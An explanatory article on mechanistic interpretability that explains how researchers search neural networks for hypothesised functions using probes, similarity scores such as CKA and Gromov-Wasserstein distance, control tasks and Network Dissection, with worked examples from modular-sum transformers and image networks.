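# Locating the parts of a neural network that implement a hypothesised function

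## What it means to search a network for a hypothesised function

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. The steps depend on weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from input to output. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the weights and the intermediate numbers the network produces.

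A researcher often starts by suspecting that a network computes a particular function. For example, a network that adds three numbers may well add two of them first, and a language model that judges film reviews may contain something that responds to praise. Once the function is defined precisely enough, anyone can calculate its value for any input without looking inside the network. The researcher then has to find out whether some part of the network also produces those values, and if so, which part.

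### The parts of a network

A layer is one stage of the series. It takes a list of numbers from the previous stage, multiplies them by its weights and usually passes the results through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The activation of a part of the network is the number or list of numbers it produces for a given input, and a neuron is a single position in such a list. For language models, "neuron" has a narrower meaning. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use it only for the intermediate positions of feed-forward layers, one kind of layer, and count a neuron as having fired when its value is positive.

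Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

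Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and the other terms are what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer have added so far. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to other tokens, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one token at a time.

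Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so searching for a function among individual neurons is often disappointing. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions (fixed combinations of neurons) from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is called a feature. There can be far more features than numbers in the activation. For example, the GPT-2 autoencoders in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers. A feature's strength on a given input is a single number, like a neuron's, so a search can treat features and neurons the same way, and "unit" refers to either.

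Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" in two senses. Sometimes it means something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes it means the property of the input that this thing stands for, such as a curve or positive sentiment. A search tests whether a candidate inside the network stands for the target property. Calling both the candidate and the property "the sentiment feature" assumes that they match before anyone has tested it.

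### Target, search space and score

*Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, IBM Research, 2024) treats the task as a similarity search with three elements: a target, a search space of candidates, and a measure of how closely each candidate matches the target.

The target is a function f₀ that gives a definite value for every input. Naming the network's overall behaviour is rarely enough to specify f₀. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a cash register, which could add in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, using different steps and internal symbols. When adding 7 and 5, a decimal machine produces a lowest digit of 2 on the way to its answer, while a binary machine produces a lowest digit of 0. Someone who searches a binary machine for the decimal digit may not find it, even though the machine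 adds correctly.

The search space is the set of activations that could be compared with the hypothesised function f₀. Any intermediate activation is a candidate, because it depends on the network's input and is therefore the output of some function f. There are relatively few candidates if the search covers only whole layers and their sub-steps. The small three-block transformer in which Gao and colleagues look for planted sums has 93 of these. There are more individual neurons, and vastly more sets of neurons, since just ten neurons form 1,023 non-empty sets. If directions in a layer's activation are also candidates, there are infinitely many.

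To score a candidate, the researcher picks test inputs X = {x₁, …, xₙ}, works out the target's outputs Y₀ = f₀(X), runs the network to collect the candidate's outputs Y = f(X), and computes D(Y₀, Y). Gao and colleagues use a distance for D, so zero means a perfect match. Other measures, such as accuracy or correlation, rise as the match improves. Either way, D compares only the outputs of f₀ and f, not how they compute them.

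The choice of score includes an assumption about which differences to ignore. Suppose the target is a + b and the test inputs are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2), so that Y₀ is 3, 4, 4. A neuron with activations 6, 8, 8 is at a Euclidean distance of about 6.4 from the target, which looks like a poor match even though each activation is exactly twice the sum. The same neuron would match perfectly under a score that allows rescaling.

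Researchers usually permit such things by training a probe, a small model that predicts the target's value from a candidate's activation, and using its error as D. A linear probe predicts with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. Training a probe on a long activation is itself a search, because it picks the best direction out of infinitely many. As a result, a linear probe with 768 weights can generally fit any target, even random numbers, on 768 or fewer inputs. The score therefore has to come from inputs that weren't used to fit the probe. It also helps to run the same search on random labels or on an untrained network, where there is nothing to find, to get the score that a real match has to beat.

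### Starting from the algorithm or from the location

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call a search that begins with a target "what-then-where". Researchers write down a candidate algorithm, then look for the parts of the network whose states correspond to the algorithm's intermediate values. The paper contrasts this with "where-then-what", in which researchers first find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and then ask what its components compute.

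The paper illustrates both approaches with a vision network that recognises rectangles. In the what-then-where approach, a researcher might suppose that the network checks for right angles, label every image by where its right angles are, and search for activations that vary with the labels. In the where-then-what approach, the researcher would remove components until only the circuit needed to recognise rectangles remained, then look at which images activate each remaining component. The removal stage requires no hypothesis about how the network recognises rectangles. It is scored by circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network.

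Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make much the same distinction between finding components for given roles and finding the roles of given components. They object that the first strategy can find only the concepts somebody was already looking for. That seems right, and Méloux and colleagues add that nobody has a systematic way of choosing which algorithms to try. But the second strategy mostly postpones the problem. Once a researcher proposes that some component of a circuit detects right angles, that proposal is also a hypothesis, and testing it requires target values, test inputs and a score. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated such proposals as conclusions.

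### What the form of the comparison can miss

Gao and colleagues give a miniature case in which a natural score goes wrong. The target is sin(x) and the candidate computes its square. Choose four inputs at which the sine takes these values:

| x | Target, sin(x) | Candidate, sin²(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −π/2 | −1 | 1 |
| −π/6 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| π/6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| π/2 | 1 | 1 |

The products of the paired values sum to zero (−1 − 0.125 + 0.125 + 1 = 0). Because the target's values also average zero, the linear correlation is zero. A search that ranks candidates by correlation would put this one at the bottom, along with pure noise, even though the target's value determines the candidate's value exactly.

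Gao and colleagues conclude that a search may need a more powerful probe than a linear one. Here, a more powerful probe helps only if it predicts the candidate from the target, which it can do perfectly with a single squared term. Probes normally predict the target from the candidate, and that fails here because the candidate keeps the size of the sine but loses its sign. A candidate value of 1 occurs once with a target of −1 and once with a target of 1. No probe can distinguish these two cases from the candidate alone, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0 on all four inputs.

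The choice of inputs matters just as much, even when the candidate function stays the same. If x runs only from 0 to π, the sine is never negative, so taking a square root recovers it exactly. Even the linear correlation rises to about 0.98 when the inputs are spread evenly over that range.

Linear probes look for information in a form the network can readily use. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) calls linearly decodable information in the brain "explicit" because downstream neurons can plausibly read it out in a single step. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the worry that a probe more complex than the network may learn a function that the network itself could not. But linear probes can completely miss values that are encoded nonlinearly, as the sine example shows, so any choice of probe affects what the search finds.

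### Carrying, computing and using a value

A candidate can match the target well without computing it. Suppose one neuron in a layer holds the input a and another holds the input b, both unchanged. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on each neuron recovers a + b exactly, but the probe does the addition, not the network. A more flexible probe could also recover a × b, the remainder of a + b after division by ten, and whether a exceeds b from the same layer.

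The layer carries the sum, in the sense that a probe can read the sum from it. Probing alone does not support the separate claims that the layer computes the sum, producing it from inputs that did not already hold it in that form, or that the network uses the sum, meaning that later parts depend on it.

Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the difference between carrying information and computing a function from it, and *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) applies the phrase to machine learning. The retina contains all the visual information a person needs to recognise a face, but it does not do the recognising itself. Processing cannot add information about the input, so if each layer works only from the one before, an unlimited probe that can decode something from a late layer can also decode it from any earlier layer or from the raw input.

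To argue that a layer computes a value, a researcher can apply the same limited probe to the layer's input and output and check whether it is much more accurate on the output. A linear probe can't show this for a + b, because it succeeds on both. Better evidence is a single neuron whose activation rises with the sum and is the same for 2 + 5 as for 3 + 4, when no neuron one layer earlier behaves this way.

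Evidence that a network uses an activation has to come from an intervention, which replaces the activation while the network runs and records what happens to the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "the capital of France is" but swaps in an activation from its run on "the capital of Italy is". Swapping activations between two inputs like this is called an interchange intervention. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the activation matters to what differs between the prompts. The swap doesn't test what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

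*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Even if changing a component clearly affects the output, that effect may be consistent with several accounts of what the component does. Later components can also compensate for a disabled one, so the measured effect combines the component's own contribution with the rest of the network's reaction. The paper recommends working out from the hypothesised operation, before intervening, which quantities should change and which should not.

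Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, roughly followed that advice and found that a plausible hypothesis failed. They trained small transformers to extract the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The answer is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, where the half-brackets mean rounding down; with N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, it is 15. The formula suggests three values to look for in the network, namely the power B^D, the quotient N/B^D and the rounded quotient. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B that were not in the training data. At the token for D, linear probes recovered the power with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96 (R² is the share of the target's variation that the probe accounts for). Regression on the raw numbers N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50 respectively, so the network had apparently done some computation on its inputs.

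A comparison with untrained networks partly weakened that impression. Much of the same information was already decodable from networks with the same architecture and no training. For the quotient-like targets, training closed only about 33% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one, even at the best layer. The interventions gave stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the D token with what the same token would have supplied on another input. If the quotient travelled along this route, a donor input with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. A donor that differed only in D switched the answer to the donor's in 99.84% of cases. The output positions apparently read from that token which digit to report, but not the quotient information present in the same activation.

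This result covers only one route, so the quotient could matter elsewhere. That is less likely given a wider search over attention connections, which found that N, B and D mostly travel separately to the output positions and combine only there.

### Agreement beyond the test inputs

Under Gao and colleagues' definition, two functions with a small D are similar only "locally at a set of points X". Suppose again that the target is a + b, that the test inputs are the 25 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 4, and that some neuron holds the last digit of the sum. The neuron matches the target on every pair, since no sum exceeds 8. If the numbers extend to 9, it fails on the 45 of 100 pairs that sum to 10 or more. No statistic computed on the original 25 pairs could have revealed this, because the two functions are identical on those pairs.

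The same problem is harder to see in real data. In an example from *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, a probe must read off the height of whichever object the instruction names. If that object was the red mug in every training example, the probe may have learned to report the red mug's height regardless of the instruction. The suggested check is to change the inputs, for instance by naming a different object, and apply the same probe without retraining it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) raises the related concern that patterns in activations from a body of text may be properties of the text and not of the model, which is one reason to examine the weights as well.

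Interventions have the same limit because they also run on particular inputs. Méloux and colleagues note that in practice researchers estimate the agreement from a random sample because they cannot try every combination. A computer can check all four cases of a function of two binary inputs, or all 3,481 pairs of whole numbers below 59. Nobody can list every input to a language model, so the choice of test inputs becomes part of the claim.

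## Finding planted intermediate sums by comparing whole layers

A search method is easiest to judge on a network whose contents are already known. Gao and colleagues built such a network by training a small transformer to produce particular intermediate sums at particular points, then searched its activations for those sums. The network takes two whole numbers below 59, so there are 3,481 possible inputs.

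### A network with sums in known places

The task chains three modular sums. A modular sum is the remainder left after dividing an ordinary sum by a fixed number, the modulus. For inputs a and b, the steps are:

c₁ = (a + b) mod 59

c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31

c = (c₂ + b) mod 17

If a = 40 and b = 30, then c₁ is 70 mod 59, or 11. That makes c₂ equal to 41 mod 31, or 10, and the final answer is 40 mod 17, or 6.

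The transformer has three blocks, each with an attention layer of four heads and a feed-forward layer. Gao and colleagues trained the blocks one at a time. They attached a temporary linear layer to the end of block 1 and trained the two together to predict c₁ and b, the values that the next step needs. They then removed the linear layer, froze block 1's weights and trained block 2 in the same way to predict c₂ and b. Finally, they froze block 2 and trained block 3 to predict c. They called this network Model L. They also trained a comparison network, Model E, end to end from the final answers alone, so its earlier blocks were not trained to hold particular values. Both networks predicted every held-out answer correctly.

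The 93 candidates from the previous section are 31 activations from each block. Seven belong to the block as a whole, including the residual stream where it enters and leaves the block. The other 24 come from the heads. Each head contributes its keys, queries and values (three sets of numbers, which it calculates by multiplying the residual stream by weights), its attention scores before and after normalisation, and its output. In Model L, the right location is the residual stream at the end of block 1 for c₁ and at the end of block 2 for c₂.

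### Scores that compare the same inputs

The target is one number per input, but the candidates are vectors of different lengths. A residual stream activation here has 128 numbers, a head's key has 32 and the middle of the feed-forward layer has 512. To compare them, put the candidate's activations in a table R, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and put the target in a second table T with the same rows. T can have a single column containing the sum, or one column for each possible sum, with a 1 in the column that applies and zeros elsewhere. The second option is called one-hot coding, and it makes any two different sums equally far apart.

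In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey dozens of scores for comparing two such tables and record which changes to the activations leave each score unchanged.

The simplest option is linear regression, the linear probe from the previous section. Its score is the residual, the share of T's variation that the probe's prediction misses. Changing the candidate in any way that a linear map can reverse doesn't affect the residual, because the regression picks different weights to compensate. Such changes include reordering the neurons, rotating the whole activation, stretching some neurons more than others and adding a constant to each. Klabunde and colleagues give a shorter list for linear regression that omits uneven stretching, because they require the score to stay the same when T is changed as well as the candidate. Stretching one column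 of T makes errors in that column count for more.

A non-linear probe replaces the linear probe's weighted sum with a small neural network, so it can also undo non-linear changes to the activation, such as squaring a positive number. Which changes it can undo depends on its size and how well it is trained. With enough capacity and data, it gives a perfect score to any candidate that determines the target's value.

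Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, treats the two tables symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of R's columns and a weighted sum of T's columns whose correlation across the inputs is as high as possible. It then finds a second pair in the same way, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as columns in the smaller table. The score is the average of the correlations. If T has only one column, there is only one correlation, and its square is the share of variation that linear regression explains. Invertible linear changes to either table, with or without added constants, do not change the score.

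CCA ignores invertible linear changes, which is reasonable in that a following linear layer could reverse them, so the network's output need not depend on them. However, Klabunde and colleagues also report that CCA becomes useless when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs. It then rates all full-rank representations as equivalent, for much the same reason that a probe with 768 weights can fit random numbers on 768 inputs.

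Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between inputs, so it does not need to match the columns of R to those of T. For each pair of inputs, it measures the distance between their activations in R and the distance between their target values in T. With 3,481 inputs, this gives two lists of about six million distances, and the score is the correlation between them. Reordering, rotating or reflecting the neurons does not change this score, nor does adding a constant to each neuron or multiplying all of them by the same positive number. Stretching a single neuron does change it, because that moves some inputs further apart than others. Other versions of RSA behave differently. The original version, from neuroscience, compares activations by correlation instead of distance, and a rotation can change its result.

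Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also works with pairs of inputs. It subtracts each column's mean, then takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives one square table for R and another for T. It multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by a normalising term to give a score between 0 and 1. The usual linear form of CKA is unaffected by the same changes as the distance version of RSA.

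All these scores compare the candidate's activation with the target's value on the same input, so shuffling the rows of R but not those of T would generally make a good score drop sharply.

### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The score that Gao and colleagues propose, Gromov-Wasserstein distance, does not keep the inputs together in this way. It starts, like RSA, by calculating the distances between inputs within each table. Write D_R(i, k) for the distance between inputs i and k in the candidate, and D_T(j, l) for the distance between inputs j and l in the target. The method then searches for the matching between the rows of R and the rows of T that makes the two sets of distances agree best:

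GW(R, T) = min over π of Σ (D_R(i, k) − D_T(j, l))² π_ij π_kl

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Here π_ij is the weight that the matching assigns to pairing row i of R with row j of T, and each of the n rows has a total weight of 1/n. If each row has exactly one partner, the sum is the average squared difference between matched distances. It is zero when the two sets of points have exactly the same shape.

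As *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* (2026) puts it, the method "compares pairwise distance patterns" instead of coordinates. Rotations, reflections, reorderings of neurons and added constants don't change the score, because they don't change the distances within a table. Shuffling the rows of R also has no effect. Rescaling the activations does change the score, so the researcher has to choose a scale first. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), for instance, divides the distances in each layer by their mean.

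Gao and colleagues say they chose this score mainly because layers differ in size and the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, but RSA and CKA already handle both problems. One of their own baselines subtracts one table of distances from the other, which they describe in an appendix as an approximation to Gromov-Wasserstein distance with every input matched to itself. Gromov-Wasserstein distance adds the freedom to match an input with a different one. When Gao and colleagues compared five random pairs of layers in BERT, an early transformer language model, on 16 Yelp reviews, the best matchings did pair reviews with other reviews.

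### Where the searches placed the sums

The table lists the best-matching candidates, with the distance or error in brackets. The linear and non-linear probes come from an appendix to the paper.

| Network and score | c₁ | c₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model L, Gromov-Wasserstein | End of block 1 (0.02) | End of block 2 (0.03) | Nine candidates, including the ends of blocks 2 and 3 (about 0.04) |
| Model L, linear probe | End of block 1 and 21 others (0) | End of block 2 and 21 others (0) | End of block 3 and one other (0) |
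| Model E, linear probe | No match (0.52 at best) | No match (0.93 at best) | End of block 3 and five others (0) |
| Model E, non-linear probe | End of block 1 and 15 others (0) | End of block 1 and four others (0) | End of block 3 and nine others (0) |

For c₁ and c₂ in Model L, Gromov-Wasserstein distance identifies only the location where training put the sum. The linear probe also finds that location, but 21 others tie with it. Many of the ties for c₁ are in block 2, which receives the sum through the residual stream. The block's keys, queries and values are linear functions of that stream, so a linear probe can still read c₁ from them. Gromov-Wasserstein distance doesn't select them, probably because reducing 128 numbers to a key of 32 changes the distances between inputs.

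The comparison reverses for the final sum, c. The linear probe narrows it down to two candidates, while Gromov-Wasserstein distance leaves nine at about 0.04. One of the nine is the end of block 2, before block 3 has run, where the linear probe could not read c perfectly. So a small distance does not guarantee that a simple readout can recover the target's values. It's also hard to judge how small 0.02 is, because Gao and colleagues report distances for the three sums they trained the network to calculate, but none for a sum that there is no reason to expect the network to contain.

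### Addition and subtraction at distance zero

The small example below illustrates the consequences of re-matching. It follows from the definition of Gromov-Wasserstein distance and is not a finding of the paper.

With modulus p = 3, the smallest for which (a + b) mod p and (a − b) mod p are different functions, there are nine pairs of inputs. Matching each pair (a, b) with (a, −b mod 3) swaps b = 1 and b = 2 and leaves b = 0 unchanged.

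| Input (a, b) | (a + b) mod 3 | (a − b) mod 3 | Matched input | (a − b) mod 3 at the matched input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | (0, 2) | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | 1 |

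The second and last columns are identical because subtracting −b is the same as adding b. The distance between the sums of any two inputs therefore equals the distance between the differences of their matched inputs. Every term with nonzero weight in the formula is zero, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two functions is also zero.

Comparing the functions' values on the same inputs gives the opposite result. The sum and the difference agree only when b = 0, on three of the nine inputs, which is the rate expected from guessing. Each of the nine combinations of a sum and a difference occurs exactly once, so knowing one gives no information about the other. With one-hot coding, linear regression explains none of the variation, and CCA and CKA are both zero. The best possible non-linear probe is right a third of the time. RSA gives a correlation of −1/3. Even the Gromov-Wasserstein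 formula distinguishes the functions if each input must be matched to itself. If any two different values are a distance of 1 apart, the formula gives 36/81, or about 0.44.

The same argument works for a modulus of 59, with each non-zero b matched to 59 − b. Two functions at Gromov-Wasserstein distance zero are equally far from everything else. If Gao and colleagues had searched Model L using all 3,481 inputs, each of the 93 candidates would therefore have received the same score for (a − b) mod 59 as for c₁. The scores for the raw input a would also have been the same, because a takes each of its 59 values exactly 59 times, as c₁ does. (They used a random sample of 1,000 inputs, which cut each calculation from two minutes to five seconds, so small differences would have appeared.) The distance of 0.02 at the end of block 1 is therefore no evidence that the network adds a and b instead of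 subtracting them or passing on a. The evidence that it adds them comes from how the network was trained and from the probe.

This weakness is probably less serious when both sides of the comparison are layers of a language model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compared layers on 256 passages of text and found that pairs with high CKA generally had a low Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Activations for real passages differ in many ways and are much less regular than the values of a modular sum, so there are fewer ways to swap passages without changing anything.

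### How strong a probe may be

A probe keeps track of the inputs, but its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned rather than what the layer represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this that researchers still use. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe that does this can score highly because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

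They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger non-linear probe gained 0.1 points over the linear one on parts of speech, but more than 20 points on random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain may simply reflect the probe's extra capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, mostly didn't help.

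Selectivity also changed their comparison of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the raw words, so its probes may have relied more on recognising them. A probe on an untrained version of the network was almost as accurate as one on the trained second layer (96.3%), but its selectivity was only 20.6 points. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that training had added almost nothing to the second layer.

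However, non-linear probes remained more accurate than simpler ones, even after careful tuning, on the harder task of predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. Some of the grammatical information was apparently in a form that the simpler probes could not extract.

Later work disputed what the control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. The same probes had substantially lower control accuracy on a randomised network, so the activations must have contributed too. Selectivity is therefore best understood as a property of a probe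 and a layer together, which is close to how Hewitt and Liang present it.

Recent studies have kept the idea but adapted the control to rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a language model will recover the right answer from a particular state in its reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than others, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

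*Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats its label shuffling ten times for each of three trained networks, which matters because a single shuffle can produce a high or low score by luck. On a task that asks whether a count is odd or even, the control probes average between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reach at least 99.97%. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random labels and random directions, and finds that these controls differ more in the spread of their scores than in their averages. It therefore compares the real score with each control's spread as well as its average.

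The broadest recommendations come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that detected apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. In the paper's demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy from a BERT network with random weights. The paper recommends comparing results with shuffled labels, fully randomised networks, networks with one randomised block and partly trained networks, and reporting the uncertainty in each result. These comparisons can take little compute when analysing an existing network. With twenty random versions, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/21, which is below 0.05.

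No control shows that the network uses the information the probe reads, so Barez and colleagues also recommend intervening along the probe's direction. They further recommend repeated runs with different random seeds and samples of training data.

### The planted sums and the network trained end to end

In Model L, the linear probe was almost certain to succeed, because training had adjusted block 1 until a linear layer attached at the same point, the end of the block, could read c₁. The experiment shows that a search can recover a sum planted in an easily readable form, but not that networks represent intermediate sums this way unless they are specifically trained to.

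Model E is a better guide to that, and the linear probe fails on it for both intermediate sums. Gao and colleagues take this to suggest that Model E does not learn any function of c₁ and c₂. They also suggest that it may work with sines and cosines of the numbers, in which case the target was in the wrong form. But a network can solve the task without either intermediate sum. Each modular step adds a number and then subtracts some multiple of the modulus, so the final answer equals a + 3b, minus either 0 or 59, minus some multiple of 31, minus some multiple of 17. With a = 40 and b = 30, that is 130 − 59 − 31 − 34 = 6. A network could calculate a + 3b directly and separately work out how much to subtract.

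The non-linear probe finds both sums perfectly in Model E, which seems to contradict the linear result. Gao and colleagues argue that the probe is detecting something real, because it fails at many candidates in block 3, with only about 1% accuracy for c₁, compared with about 1.7% by chance. These failures show that the probe cannot produce c₁ from any activation whatsoever. But they would also occur if the earlier blocks contained information about a and b that was no longer present in block 3. At the end of block 1, a and b may both be available, and the probe may be doing the modular addition itself.

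The paper has no control task that would settle this, and the one used for parts of speech would not work here. Each pair of numbers occurs only once, so if every pair had its own random label, any probe would score at chance on held-out pairs. A more informative control would be a function with the same structure that the network does not need for its task, such as (5a + b) mod 59. If the probe predicts this function from the end of block 1 as accurately as it predicts c₁, its accuracy on c₁ is weak evidence of what the block computes.

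### Searching without a target

Gao and colleagues are mainly interested in networks for which nobody has a target to propose. For these networks, they calculate the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between every pair of layers and look for groups of layers that are close to each other. A large distance between neighbouring layers suggests that the network has started doing something different, but doesn't show what it is doing. In a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, the first big change came at the ninth of twelve blocks. Fine-tuning only the last four blocks gave 97.43% accuracy, compared with 97.87% for fine-tuning the whole model, which fits the idea that most of the task-specific change happens in those blocks. CKA showed similar groups, with more variation inside them.

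Model L can be used to check this approach because the places where its functions change are known. The paper finds three main groups among the model's 93 activations and points out that the network learned three functions, but the groups do not match the boundaries between those functions. Each block has 31 activations, and one group contains activations 20 to 44 and 52 to 72, so it includes activations from all three blocks. Another group contains activations 12 to 19 and 45 to 51. In the paper's single-block network, the attention scores occupy positions 13 to 20. If Model L lists its activations in the same order, the attention scores in its second block occupy positions 44 to 51, so this second group consists mostly of attention scores from two blocks that compute different sums.

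## Matching single units to a concept or a quantity

A single unit produces one number for each input, so it is simpler to compare with a target than a layer, which produces a vector for each input and needs a probe or a table of distances. Running the network on n test inputs gives a vector of the unit's activations, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). If the target is a concept such as "dog", someone labels the same inputs, which gives a second vector, c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is 1 if input i shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. Labels can also be fractions, such as the share of raters who saw a dog.

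### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used this comparison to search image networks systematically. Earlier researchers had found units that respond to lamps or bicycle wheels, often by looking at the images that activated each unit most. Bau and colleagues instead tested every unit against 1,197 labelled concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The labels came from Broden, a dataset they made by combining several collections of images, most of which have labels for individual pixels.

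The networks were convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a grid of activations. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged each grid to the size of its image and marked the region M where the unit was above that level. The labels give another region, L, where the concept appears. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

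IoU = (total pixels in both M and L) / (total pixels in M or L or both)

Both totals run over the whole dataset, except for images that have no labels of the relevant kind. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with an overlap of eight pixels, but it is still far above chance. If each region covered 0.5% of the dataset, random placement would give an average overlap of about half a pixel. The fixed activation level also limits the score for common concepts. A unit that is active on 0.5% of pixels cannot score above 0.04 for a colour that covers 12.5% of them, even if every active pixel has that colour. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

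They also asked people to check the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. The check covered only units for which raters had accepted a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers respond to, and a unit can score well only for a concept that Broden labels.

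Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are sensible candidates for matching to concepts. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The next layer could reverse the rotation, so the rotated layer was just as useful for classifying scenes. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A linear probe, RSA or CKA would have given the same score before and after the rotation. In this network, concepts line up with individual units much more often than with random directions. Some other directions might match concepts better still, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find them.

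*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical of the results. Even in ResNet, the most interpretable network by Bau and colleagues' measure, only a small fraction of units have an IoU above 4% with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

### A unit that responds to pets

Finding a concept that overlaps with a unit's activations is easier than finding the right one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active only on the first three, and its correct description is "pet".

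| Concept | Labels | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Recall here is the share of activating inputs that show the concept. If two of three activating images show a dog, the recall for "dog" is 2/3. Precision is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit. These names follow from treating the concept labels as predictions of when the unit will be active. Papers that treat the unit as a classifier for the concept swap the two names.

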